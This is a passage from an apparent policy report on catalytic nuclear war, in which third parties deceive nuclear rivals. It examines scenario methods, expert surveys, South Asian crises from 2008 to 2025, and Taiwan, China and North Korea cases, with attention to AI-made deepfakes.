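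Johnson judges a scenario by whether it changes how people think, whether or not it comes true. That standard is sensible for training officials but weak for evidence, since a misleading story can change minds too. Scenarios are strongest as evidence against claims that something is impossible. A planner who insists that no outsider could draw China and the United States into a nuclear war has to say which part of a consistent story could not happen. But the story doesn't show how likely such a war is, and Johnson deliberately gives no probabilities.

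### The conjunction error

People tend to find an event more plausible when someone describes it vividly and specifically. Johnson knows this and hopes to use it to make officials take improbable dangers seriously. But every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Someone who rates a detailed story as more likely than a plain event that the story includes is making the conjunction error. With invented figures:

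P(B and C fight a nuclear war this decade) = 1%

P(hackers frame B, and B and C fight a nuclear war this decade) = 1% × 5% = 0.05%

The 5 per cent is the share of such wars in which hackers framed B. Even if that share were 100 per cent, the second line would only be as likely as the first. It can still feel more likely because it gives a reason for the war.

A scenario can be plausible at every step and still be improbable as a whole. If it has eight steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening as written, the chance of reaching the ending is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. Johnson accepts that a longer causal chain makes the outcome less predictable and favours short ones, yet his own scenario of a false flag against China and the United States takes about eight steps to reach a nuclear strike.

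He replies, in effect, that a scenario stands for a family of similar ones. Each may look improbable or preventable, but together they show how technologies could interact. This is a fair point, because the hackers could attack a radar instead of a satellite, and the probabilities of the separate versions add up. But the family also includes versions that authors seldom write, in which one side telephones the other and the crisis ends.

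Experts who are not promoting a particular story can also fix on one sequence of events. Most participants at the Carnegie workshops said that escalation was hard to predict. Yet their estimates implied that if a crisis did become an all-out war, there was a 70 to 75 per cent chance that it had followed the route each of them thought most likely, out of 16 possible routes. For each scenario, participants chose between five and eight different routes as the most likely.

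The more basic objection is that Johnson chooses how his scenarios end. He sets out to support the hypothesis that rivals with new technologies are more likely to use force in ways that could lead to nuclear war. After each scenario, he concludes that it supports the hypothesis because the escalation would have been unlikely without the technology. But he decided that the leaders would escalate, whereas players in a wargame can choose not to, so the scenarios don't test the hypothesis.

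A counterfactual that stays close to real events leaves its author less freedom. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wilfred Wan of SIPRI argues that Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, which damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers, could have had catastrophic results if Moscow had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. The counterfactual changes only Russia's belief about the attack, so readers can check the rest of the premise against the record, though Russia's response is still a guess.

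### Four questions to ask of a scenario

A reader can test any story of catalytic war without special knowledge:

- What does the third party want, and why would it risk a nuclear war to get it?
- Which checks should have exposed the deception, and why does each one fail?
- At what points could a leader stop, and what makes them go on?
- Would the story end the same way without AI?

In Johnson's 2022 false-flag story, an outsider attacks American and Chinese early-warning satellites during fighting in the South China Sea, and China eventually fires nuclear weapons at American bases on Guam. The attacker's motive is an "apocalyptic" view of the world, which might suit a terrorist cult but hardly the criminals and state proxies Johnson also lists as possible culprits. He assumes the attack is untraceable, and he never mentions ground radars, which would still show no missiles coming.

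Leaders in the scenario could stop at several points. Washington chooses to hack China's military network, and Beijing chooses to hand some launch authority to AI-supported systems and then to strike. Fear and public pressure explain these choices, but no adviser argues for waiting. AI plays a role mainly when Beijing delegates authority, and a frightened leadership could just as well launch the same strike without AI.

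Lin's story of a NATO exercise has no plotter, so it fails the first question. A weak answer reveals which step the author has assumed, but it doesn't show that the scenario is impossible.

### Who takes part

Williams and colleagues emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks, and 110 experts completed the first survey. They asked people to nominate both colleagues who agreed with them and colleagues who disagreed. Most of the experts still came from universities and think tanks, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, partly because the survey was only in English. People who think nuclear war is a serious danger may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would push the estimates up. Experts in advocacy groups tended to give higher estimates and those with government ties lower ones, but the differences were not statistically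 significant.

The Carnegie workshops had a similar gap, because the participants were mostly predicting how foreign leaders would behave. Three of the five thresholds are decisions by North Korea, Russia or China, yet nobody on the published list of participants works at an institution in any of those countries.

Age may affect how people answer questions about AI, as it seemed to at RAND's workshops. About 40 per cent of the experts in the 2024 survey were under 35, while roughly three-quarters of the respondents to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), a survey of strategists and foresight specialists, were over 50. The latter had 447 respondents from 72 countries, according to the Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, but about half were American citizens. Two such panels could disagree about AI simply because their members were different.

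The field is also small, and the same people appear repeatedly. Graham Stacey and Tong Zhao gave interviews that helped shape the 2024 survey, and Andreas Persbo co-wrote it. All three are on Carnegie's list of participants, as is Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame on hacked nuclear command. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

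The researchers built the 2024 survey's questions from topics that their interviewees raised, so the interviewees influenced what the survey could find. The researchers acknowledge that the policies leaned towards arms reduction. Estimating catalytic risk would also require people who know how deception operations succeed and fail, such as former intelligence officers and hacking investigators, but neither study set out to recruit them.

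## Third parties in the rivalry of China, India and Pakistan

The median participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would not have raised their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe after a terrorist attack in India that India blamed on Pakistan-based militants. Specialists on South Asia are often more worried. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) argue that risks still theoretical in Washington and Beijing are already "operational" in South Asia. Recent history offers a partial check, because the region's governments have received false or ambiguous signals several times.

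### Why South Asia

Missiles fired between India and Pakistan arrive within minutes. The Indian missile that accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022 flew for less than seven minutes. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a flight that short would leave no time to launch on warning.

Deception by a third party matters less while neither India nor Pakistan keeps its nuclear weapons ready to fire. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Topychkanov, 2020), optimists and pessimists agree that neither government wants a nuclear war. Pessimists fear that one could happen anyway, because crises recur and the two countries' control and early-warning systems are underdeveloped. Optimists point to the "operationally dormant" state of the arsenals in peacetime. A deceived leader would first have to get the weapons ready, which would give others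 time to expose the deception.

This safeguard may be weakening. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reports that India has increasingly worked to store its missiles in sealed tubes, which allow the warhead to stay permanently attached. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India may now occasionally deploy a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

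The region also has armed groups with a motive to provoke a conflict. Brookings (2016) suggests that the planners of the 2008 Mumbai attack may have hoped to start a war between India and Pakistan. Such a group would not need to disguise itself, since India tends to hold Pakistan responsible for militants based there. This makes it much easier to get the victim to blame its rival, which is hard for a forger elsewhere.

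It is less clear whether these groups count as third parties. If Pakistani officials ordered an attack, it would be a provocation by one of the two rivals. An attack would be catalytic only if the militants sought a war or crisis for their own reasons.

Disputed borders in Kashmir and the Himalayas create frequent risks of a clash, and outside powers have a stake in the outcome. Kempkey and colleagues write that India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. Their model, in which smaller wars draw in great powers, applies here.

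None of these reasons depends on AI. Topychkanov's volume, which grew out of a 2019 workshop in Colombo, does not accept that AI could cause a nuclear war between India and either neighbour in the foreseeable future. The main reason it gives is that India and Pakistan had so few military uses for AI, which has since changed.

### A telephone call in November 2008

Gunmen attacked Mumbai on 26 November 2008, in a siege that killed 171 people, according to The Washington Times (2008). Two days later, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved against those responsible.

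Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, reported that Zardari's staff had skipped the usual checks, which were to take a message, consult the foreign ministry and diplomats in India, and call back. Instead they put the caller through, and many in the presidency concluded that India was preparing for war. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and a special plane brought the foreign minister back from Delhi.

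Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. Officials told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. Calm began to return late on Saturday, about 24 hours after the call. A diplomat with knowledge of the calls confirmed Dawn's report to Reuters. These accounts describe an air force alert but no preparations to use nuclear weapons.

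American officials feared that Pakistan might strike first to pre-empt an Indian attack, according to the Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis*. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, could not at first reach Mukherjee and began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When she reached him, he asked whether he would be in Calcutta if he were preparing for war. Pakistan meanwhile asked China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to convey its concerns to Washington.

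A year later, Pakistani investigators named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison for the murder of the journalist Daniel Pearl. Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reports that he used a smuggled mobile phone and wanted to heighten tensions. He had also tried to deceive the Indian side:

| Person he tried to reach | Reported result |
|---|---|
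| Mukherjee, while posing as Zardari | Indian officials began checking and promised a call back |
| Zardari, while posing as Mukherjee | Staff put him through without checking |
| Pakistan's army chief | He got through, according to investigators; the army's spokesman doubted it |
| Rice | American security checks stopped him |
| President Bush | The White House did not put the call through |

If this account is right, a prisoner with a telephone attempted a double-sided attack, and it worked on the side that skipped its checks. The investigators also thought that a call from the Indian foreign ministry's number, which had seemed to prove that the threat was genuine, was India's attempt to verify the first call.

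The identification warrants caution because press accounts conflict. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* places Sheikh in a Karachi cell, while Dawn places him in Hyderabad jail. Dawn also says investigators reached their conclusions within hours, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports that Pakistan's information minister was still insisting more than a week later that the call came from "a verified official phone number" in the Indian ministry.

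Even when asked, Indian officials at first gave conflicting accounts. On 1 December an Indian diplomat told the Americans that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser denied it the same day, and the diplomat corrected the story on 3 December. US Embassy New Delhi's *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008), a diplomatic cable, concludes that no such call took place. The diplomat may have been misled by talking points that Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari called.

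A genuine call between Mukherjee and Pakistan's foreign minister that same evening may have added to the alarm. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* quotes Rice's memoir, in which Mukherjee tells her he had said Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war". The American cable records an Indian assurance that he made no threats. We therefore can't tell how much of the alert resulted from the hoax alone.

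The episode is still the closest known case to a catalytic plot. An outsider apparently deceived a nuclear-armed government about its rival's intentions, and the government put forces on alert. But the outsider may have wanted to heighten tensions without starting a nuclear war. Moving Pakistani troops away from the Afghan border, for example, would have helped militants there even if no war followed.

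AI could now let such a caller imitate Mukherjee's voice. This would help deceive staff who rely on how a caller sounds, but not those who hang up and ring the ministry back.

### The bombing and air strikes of 2019

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Muhammad, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. Twelve days later, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan carried out its own air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whom it returned on 1 March.

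Falsehoods spread quickly online, where people passed off old photographs and a video game clip as pictures of the fighting. India also claimed to have shot down a Pakistani F-16, which Pakistan denied. There is no good evidence that the online material influenced either side's choice of targets or its decision to stop. India was responding to a real bombing for which a real group had claimed responsibility.

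Pakistan also sent a nuclear signal by publicly convening the National Command Authority (NCA), the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military spokesman told the press, "I hope you know what the NCA means." The crisis shows that a militant attack can lead to air strikes and nuclear signalling between the two countries without forgery or AI.

During the air battle, an Indian air-defence crew mistakenly shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. No one had deceived the crew, but a plotter who added false radar tracks to such a battle would be exploiting existing confusion.

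### A real missile fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. According to a reconstruction by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan's air force detected the missile over India at 18:43 Pakistani time. The missile flew south-west, then turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border three minutes after detection, and crashed near Mian Channu less than four minutes later. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

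The missile was probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. *Crisis by confusion*, from the Pakistani research centre CISS, calls it nuclear-capable, but the Federation of American Scientists finds no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear warhead. In any case, Pakistani officers could not have checked the warhead while the missile was in flight.

India handled the aftermath badly. It made no public statement for two days, and Pakistani officials said it did not use the military hotline to warn them. Pakistan reportedly suspended all flights for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases and strike aircraft on alert until 14 March. India first blamed a technical malfunction. Its inquiry later blamed breaches of procedure, and the air force dismissed three officers, according to CASS, a Pakistani aerospace think tank.

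*India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) notes that Pakistan did not fire back. This is better evidence of restraint than a dismissed alarm, since the missile was real and crossed the border, and Pakistan correctly identified where it had come from. The incident also resembles the hijacking scenario of Horowitz and colleagues, in which a state's own weapon attacks its rival without its government intending it.

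The circumstances favoured restraint, though. There was no crisis, only one missile arrived, and it damaged nothing of military value. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot it down because peacetime measures differ from wartime ones. India disputed Pakistan's account of the flight path, placing the launch about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan said it had first detected the missile. If India was right, Pakistan did not fully understand its radar data.

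CISAC's *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan* emphasises that both sides projected calm, but adds "this time". Scientific American warns that such an accident during a crisis could put leaders under immense pressure to attack first. The two readings are compatible because CISAC's concerns an accident that happened outside a crisis.

### Drones, missiles and deepfakes in May 2025

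On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India began striking targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two states fought with aircraft, missiles and drones for about 88 hours before a ceasefire. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* says the United States brokered the ceasefire. SIPRI thinks some of the Pakistani air and missile bases that India attacked probably had nuclear-related roles, but it reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

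The best-documented deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, found that the voice was artificial and did not match the lip movements, and Hany Farid confirmed that the clip was fake. Several newsrooms had already reported the admission and later withdrew their reports, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish, then delete reports based on fake video*.

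In a speech, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted a fabricated front page of Britain's Daily Telegraph that called Pakistan's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The page appears to be AI-made, according to Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* reports that the newspaper found no such headline in its archives. The page was dated 10 May, the day the fighting stopped, and Dar used it to celebrate what had already happened.

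Many other falsehoods needed no AI:

- Pakistan's state news agency reported that India had fired ballistic missiles at its own city of Amritsar. Chaudhry, the subject of the deepfake, repeated on television that Indian missiles had hit Indian territory, according to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025).
- The Indian channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, as the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) recounts.
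- An Indian account called The Jaipur Dialogues urged its followers to spread any news that hurt Pakistan, "true or false", and to suppress news that hurt India. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes the post and also lists invented reports of attacks from Pakistani accounts.

Nazir and Imtiaz write that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the fighting, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. The audio is the most alarming clip but also the least well supported. They cite a commentary in Modern Diplomacy and do not identify any Indian officer who believed the audio or any unit that moved because of it.

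Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, concludes that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled" into a longer war, with a direct nuclear confrontation possible. As evidence, he notes that mainstream media in both countries ran fabricated stories of victories and that India's armed forces had to spend substantial resources countering them. According to a newspaper report Wan cites, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, put this at 15 per cent of their time. This evidence supports Lin's argument that falsehoods burden officials even when they are not believed, but it does not show that the fakes brought either government closer to using nuclear weapons.

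India's army chief, Upendra Dwivedi, later said that the two militaries had not discussed nuclear threats in their talks and that only Pakistani politicians had used nuclear rhetoric. The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026) reports his statement alongside SIPRI's warning. Dwivedi had an interest in presenting the operation as controlled, so his statement does not settle the matter either.

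No public account shows that a fake changed an official military decision in May 2025, though such a decision could remain secret for years. The large amount of AI-made and recycled material in 2025 led to retracted stories, embarrassed one minister and created a great deal of work for military staff. In 2008, by contrast, one human impersonator who reached a president contributed to an air force alert.

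No one has shown that an outsider was trying to provoke India and Pakistan. According to ThePrint, Matt Korda of SIPRI warned that strikes on nuclear-related sites, together with "third-party disinformation", had risked a nuclear crisis. But most of the known falsehoods made one side look good or the other look bad, and supporters of the two countries would have produced those anyway. A fake admission of defeat might even make the supposed winner more willing to stop fighting.

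### How a shock could travel between the pairs

India faces two nuclear-armed neighbours, and its preparations against one can alarm the other. SIPRI reports that India is increasingly developing weapons able to reach all of China while also planning for its rivalry with Pakistan. Topychkanov notes that Indian authors criticise the term "South Asia" in nuclear debates because it leaves China out. According to the same work, Pakistan wants nuclear arms control with India, but India is more concerned about China's arsenal, and China shows no interest in exchanging data with India.

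Suppose an outsider forges evidence that Chinese troops are about to attack in the Himalayas. India disperses missile launchers and moves aircraft as a precaution. Pakistan sees the launchers moving but doesn't know why, so it raises its own alert level. Indian planners, who have long prepared for a war on two fronts, may now suspect that Pakistan and China are acting together. All three states are reacting, although the outsider deceived only India, and only about China.

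A war between India and Pakistan could also draw in China. China supplies many of Pakistan's weapons, and in July 2025 India's deputy army chief, Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the May fighting. Pakistan denied receiving such help. If India believed in a future war that Chinese satellites were guiding Pakistani missiles, it might want to jam them, and China would then have to decide whether the jamming was an attack on China. A forger could try to convince India of this even if China were giving no such help.

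This chain of events has little historical support so far. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese troops fought in the Galwan Valley, and at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died. The clash did not lead to a war with Pakistan, and in February 2021 India and Pakistan recommitted to a ceasefire in Kashmir. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 did not spread to India's border with China.

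Patrons can also help stop a crisis. In 2008 Pakistan's fears reached Washington through its appeals to friendly governments, and officials there could check them with India. This route depends on the patrons talking to each other, and it would be less useful if China and the United States were also in a crisis.

### AI in warning and surveillance

Topychkanov identifies two relatively immediate dangers for the three countries. The first is that immature automated surveillance, early-warning and missile-defence systems could give false alarms, and officials located near an enemy might act on them. The second is that a country might fear a surprise nuclear attack if a neighbour deployed autonomous vehicles able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. A third party could exploit the first danger by planting a false signal, and the second by making an ordinary drone movement look like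 preparation for an attack.

Both militaries have since adopted more AI. Sahar Khan, an analyst of South Asian security, describes the change in *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. India is connecting automated air defences with AI-assisted intelligence, and in February 2026 Pakistan's air force completed an exercise that combined crewed aircraft with strike drones. Khan does not think AI runs nuclear launch systems in either country, but she worries that faster conventional fighting, combined with software that officers trust too readily, will leave political leaders less time to intervene. The News International's *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026) likewise reports that AI's role in nuclear command appears limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring.

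Drones are Khan's clearest example of how third parties could become involved. People who can identify a drone's model cannot always tell who launched it, especially when proxies are used. If an armed group attacked an Indian base with a drone launched from Pakistani territory, automated defences might react before anyone knew whether Pakistan's army was involved.

Nazir and Imtiaz worry about targeting as well. They report that an Indian officer claimed 94 per cent accuracy for an AI system used in May 2025, and infer that one strike in 17 could be wrong. If the figure means that each target is correctly identified 94 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 20 targets is:

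1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71 per cent

But the officer's figure may measure something else, and most mistakes would not involve nuclear forces. India's deliberate attacks in 2025 on bases with probable nuclear roles did not lead to nuclear use.

AI could also make deception harder. Topychkanov suggests that AI-assisted analysis of satellite images could help the three states interpret each other's movements correctly, perhaps under an agreement allowing observation flights. In the Himalayan example, Pakistan might see that India's launchers were moving towards China. But India would have to accept being watched more closely, and better surveillance could make both neighbours worry more about whether their weapons would survive an attack.

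Khan proposes more modest steps. India and Pakistan could set up a dedicated channel for drone incidents, require a second confirmation before automated air defences widen their targets, and agree informally not to hack systems close to nuclear command. The two countries already have a military hotline, which Topychkanov says they agreed in 2005 to move to a fibre-optic link. India's failure to use the hotline after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 suggests that rules about when to call matter as much as another line.

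### Pessimists, sceptics and the next attack

Pessimists can point to India's increasingly forceful responses to militant attacks. India did not attack Pakistan after the Mumbai attacks in 2008, bombed one alleged camp in 2019, and struck air bases in 2025. A militant group that wants a war has reason to think that each attack will now provoke a larger response. On 12 May 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would no longer distinguish between the masterminds of terrorism and the governments that sponsor them. If India applied that policy without carefully establishing sponsorship, a group acting alone could more easily draw the two states into a war.

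Sceptics can reply that leaders kept control in every case. India waited 12 days in 2019 and 15 days in 2025 before it struck, which is long enough to expose many forgeries, though perhaps not to learn who directed a militant cell. India has not applied Modi's policy automatically either. When a car explosion killed more than ten people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, the government called it terrorism but did not strike Pakistan.

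The crises are too few to decide between these readings by counting. India and Pakistan have had about five serious ones since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998: in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2019 and 2025. None led to nuclear use. If the crises were similar and independent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence for the chance that the next one would is:

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45 per cent

Almost nobody thinks the true chance is that high, but the case for a lower estimate has to rest on how the two governments behaved in each crisis, not on the fact that all five ended without a nuclear explosion.

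## Third parties in the nuclear crises of East Asia

South Asia has armed groups with a plausible reason to start a war between India and Pakistan. The nearest East Asian equivalent was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader predicted a nuclear war, and the cult looked into acquiring nuclear weapons. Today a third party trying to start a war in the region would more likely be a government or someone working for one, and most of those governments are very close to where the war would be fought.

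### Who could gain from a war

An ally may want to drag its protector into a war. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, who had fled to Taiwan, hoped to retake mainland China with American help. South Korea's leader, Syngman Rhee, wanted to reunify Korea by force. The political scientist Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* (2016) that Washington designed its alliances with both men partly to stop them from pulling it into a larger war. Neither man had to disguise what he was doing, so their plans fit the older meaning of "catalytic".

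Taiwan has much less to gain now. *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, from the London think tank IISS, assumes that Beijing is the most likely to use force deliberately, because the status quo suits Taipei and Washington better. Taiwan would also be the battlefield, so its leaders could not hope to escape the fighting.

North Korea might benefit if a war over Taiwan drew American forces away from Korea, but provoking one would endanger China, its main trading partner, and the fighting could easily spread to nearby American bases. Russia is better placed, because a confrontation in the Pacific would divert American weapons from Europe and most Russians live thousands of kilometres from Taiwan. This gives Moscow a motive to provoke a crisis, though not a nuclear war that might spread to Russia, and there is no public evidence that it has tried to do so.

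Russia could also affect a Taiwan war without deceiving anyone. *Adapting US strategy to account for China's transformation*, a study of an imagined Chinese invasion in 2032, concludes that China's relationship with Russia may influence whether China uses nuclear weapons first. It also suggests that third countries could help limit China's escalation.

North Korea could also set China and the United States against each other over Korea itself. Chinese and American troops fought there from 1950 to 1953, and a 1961 treaty commits China to help defend the North. A regime that expected to fall might stage an attack on itself to bring China into the conflict, but much of the war would then be fought on its own land.

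North Korean missiles could reach South Korea and Japan within minutes, so neither country could expect to escape harm in a confrontation between North Korea and the United States. A leader may still be tempted to provoke a conflict for domestic political reasons. In November 2025, a South Korean special prosecutor charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over drone flights above Pyongyang in October 2024, alleging that he wanted to provoke the North to justify martial law. Yoon denied wrongdoing. North Korea had ordered artillery units near the border to be ready to fire, but it did not attack.

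If the charge is true, South Korea's government risked a clash with nuclear-armed North Korea for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. The plan would not have been catalytic, because South Korea was itself a party to the dispute and no one wanted the United States and North Korea to fight.

### Lin's Taiwan crisis

Two of Lin's 2026 scenarios are set in Taiwan and Korea. In Drollette's description, AI worsens the crises by shaping perceptions, contaminating intelligence and disrupting the signals that nuclear-armed states use to show their intentions.

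A hypothetical crisis over Taiwan shows how these effects could combine. While China is holding a large exercise around the island, a recording appears in which Taiwan's president tells aides to prepare a declaration of independence, and fake satellite images show American nuclear bombers landing on Guam. Chinese analysts cannot rule out either story in time, so China moves missile launchers out of their garrisons. The United States doesn't know about the fake images and thinks China is preparing for war. It sends bombers to Guam as a warning, which appears to confirm the fake images.

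AI would mainly help here by making the recording sound local. According to Domino Theory's *China Seeks to Shape the Cross-Strait Battlefield Through Cognitive Warfare*, Taiwan's National Security Bureau identified two companies that Beijing had commissioned to covertly collect voice recordings in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and Hakka. The bureau did not rule out that the recordings would be used to clone Taiwanese voices. A deepfake showing the Taiwanese politician Wang Shih-chien travelling to China closely matched his manner.

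These examples suggest that China is the best equipped in the region to fake Taiwanese voices. But China is one of the two nuclear rivals, so the case would be catalytic only if an outsider, such as a Russian agency, made the fakes. An outsider would find it harder to get the accents and political details right, though language models could reduce that disadvantage.

The step from military confrontation to nuclear use has the least support. The IISS report assumes that Beijing would begin with conventional forces only, because it believes that even a large war with the United States would not necessarily turn nuclear. The study set in 2032 is more pessimistic and warns that a limited nuclear exchange could become more likely. But both works start from a war over Taiwan, so they offer little evidence that a forgery could cause one. The crisis in RAND's wargame set in Asia also escalated without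 a hidden provocateur.

### China's fear of missing an attack

A planted warning would be more dangerous if its target was especially afraid of missing a real attack. Lora Saalman, a SIPRI researcher who studies China's nuclear forces, found signs of that fear in a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Richter and Tom note that American military analysts, by contrast, usually worry about a false alarm like the one Petrov faced.

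The fear is understandable in China's case because China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and for decades had a small arsenal, so failing to detect an attack might have left it unable to retaliate. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, summarised in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), argued that AI could be destabilising just by making retaliation less credible, even if it could not find every Chinese missile. The report also warned that states could face a choice between attacking too early and losing the war.

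SIPRI's 2019 volume on AI and nuclear risk in East Asia, edited by Saalman, collected the views of 13 experts from East Asia, Russia and the United States. It focused mainly on an arms race in machine learning and autonomy. Official documents at the time gave little information about nuclear uses of AI. China's 2017 AI plan mentioned nuclear matters only in connection with power station security, and the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy did not mention nuclear uses.

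A standard result in decision theory shows what the fear implies for a planted signal. Let π be the chance of an attack before the signal arrives. A planner who wants to minimise the expected cost of errors should raise the alarm if:

P(signal | attack) / P(signal | no attack) > [(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

If the prior probability of an attack, π, is 1 per cent and a missed attack is as harmful as a false alarm, the signal has to be more than 99 times as likely in an attack as at other times. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 9.9 times, so a forger needs evidence only a tenth as convincing.

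The same preference can affect how a state combines its sensors. In the earlier illustration, hackers had one chance in ten of deceiving each kind of sensor, and so one in 100 of deceiving both. If an alarm from either sensor were enough, their chance of success would be 1 − 0.9², or 19 in 100.

But engineers who write about AI do not set China's launch policy, and they may have chosen their topics partly because they found the problems technically interesting. Saalman also cites Chinese scholars who take false alarms seriously. One at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. Another worried that officials would doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency. When China kept nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, a false alarm would probably have led first to dispersal and preparation, which take time, rather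 than straight to a launch.

By 2026 that delay had become less certain. China has built silos for hundreds of missiles, and in 2024 SIPRI estimated for the first time that China might have some warheads on high alert. A Pentagon report of December 2025 says that China's warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Saalman writes that China is also thought to be fielding other sensors, including over-the-horizon radars. In a nuclear campaign, orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, which would save time but leave fewer officers to question them. Richter and Tom write that a research director in China's missile force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

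China's declared policy has changed less. In its arms control white paper of November 2025, China repeats its no-first-use pledge and says it keeps its arsenal to the minimum its security requires, but it also lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is building. A force with these capabilities could launch before enemy warheads landed, and Beijing would still consider the launch retaliation. The pledge therefore gives limited protection against a false missile warning, although it should help against a forged video of an attack that has not begun.

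### Lin's confrontation with North Korea

North Korea has more reason than China to fear that waiting would be fatal. President Trump said in August 2026 that it had 57 nuclear warheads, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026*. If each warhead were on its own launcher and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of destroying all 57 would be 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5 per cent. Washington therefore has good reason not to strike first on doubtful evidence, but Kim Jong Un may still fear that he would not survive the first hour of an attack.

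A North Korean law of September 2022 reflects that fear. It allows nuclear use if the North judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear command is imminent, and calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. The Atlantic Council considers North Korea particularly likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way during a war, because American and South Korean conventional forces are so much stronger than its own. The step from war to nuclear use is therefore better supported in this scenario than in the Taiwan one.

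Lin's mechanisms would add a reason to think that the war was starting. In a hypothetical example, the United States and South Korea are holding their annual summer exercise. American families receive fake orders to leave the country, and a cloned voice of the American commander says that bombing will begin once they have gone. North Korean intelligence reports this to Kim, who disperses his launchers. American satellites detect them, and Washington raises its alert level.

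The faked evacuation is a well-chosen signal. Bob Woodward reports in *Fear* (2018) that in December 2017 a senior North Korean official told intermediaries that the North would treat an evacuation of American civilians as a sign of imminent attack. AI could fake the commander's voice and pictures of families at the airport, but within hours North Korean agents could see that schools were open and that nobody was boarding special flights.

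A prankster or a criminal could send the messages, so the scenario does not need a third party that wants war. If someone did want a war, suspicion would probably fall on North Korea, whose hackers are often suspected of attacks in the region. The attackers at the 2018 Winter Olympics imitated those hackers. Deceiving foreigners about Kim may be easier, since they see him mostly through state media. The Diplomat's *Synthetic Sovereign* (2025) imagines North Korean officials using a deepfake to conceal his death, and warns that adversaries could hesitate or overreact if they relied on false cues.

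The weakest step is Kim's decision to fire before an attack. The 2022 law permits it, but threatening early use is also meant to deter, and many real exercises have taken place without a North Korean attack. North Korea also does not respond only with threats. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* reports that Trump ordered a smaller exercise after the North denounced that summer's drill.

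### Two false alerts

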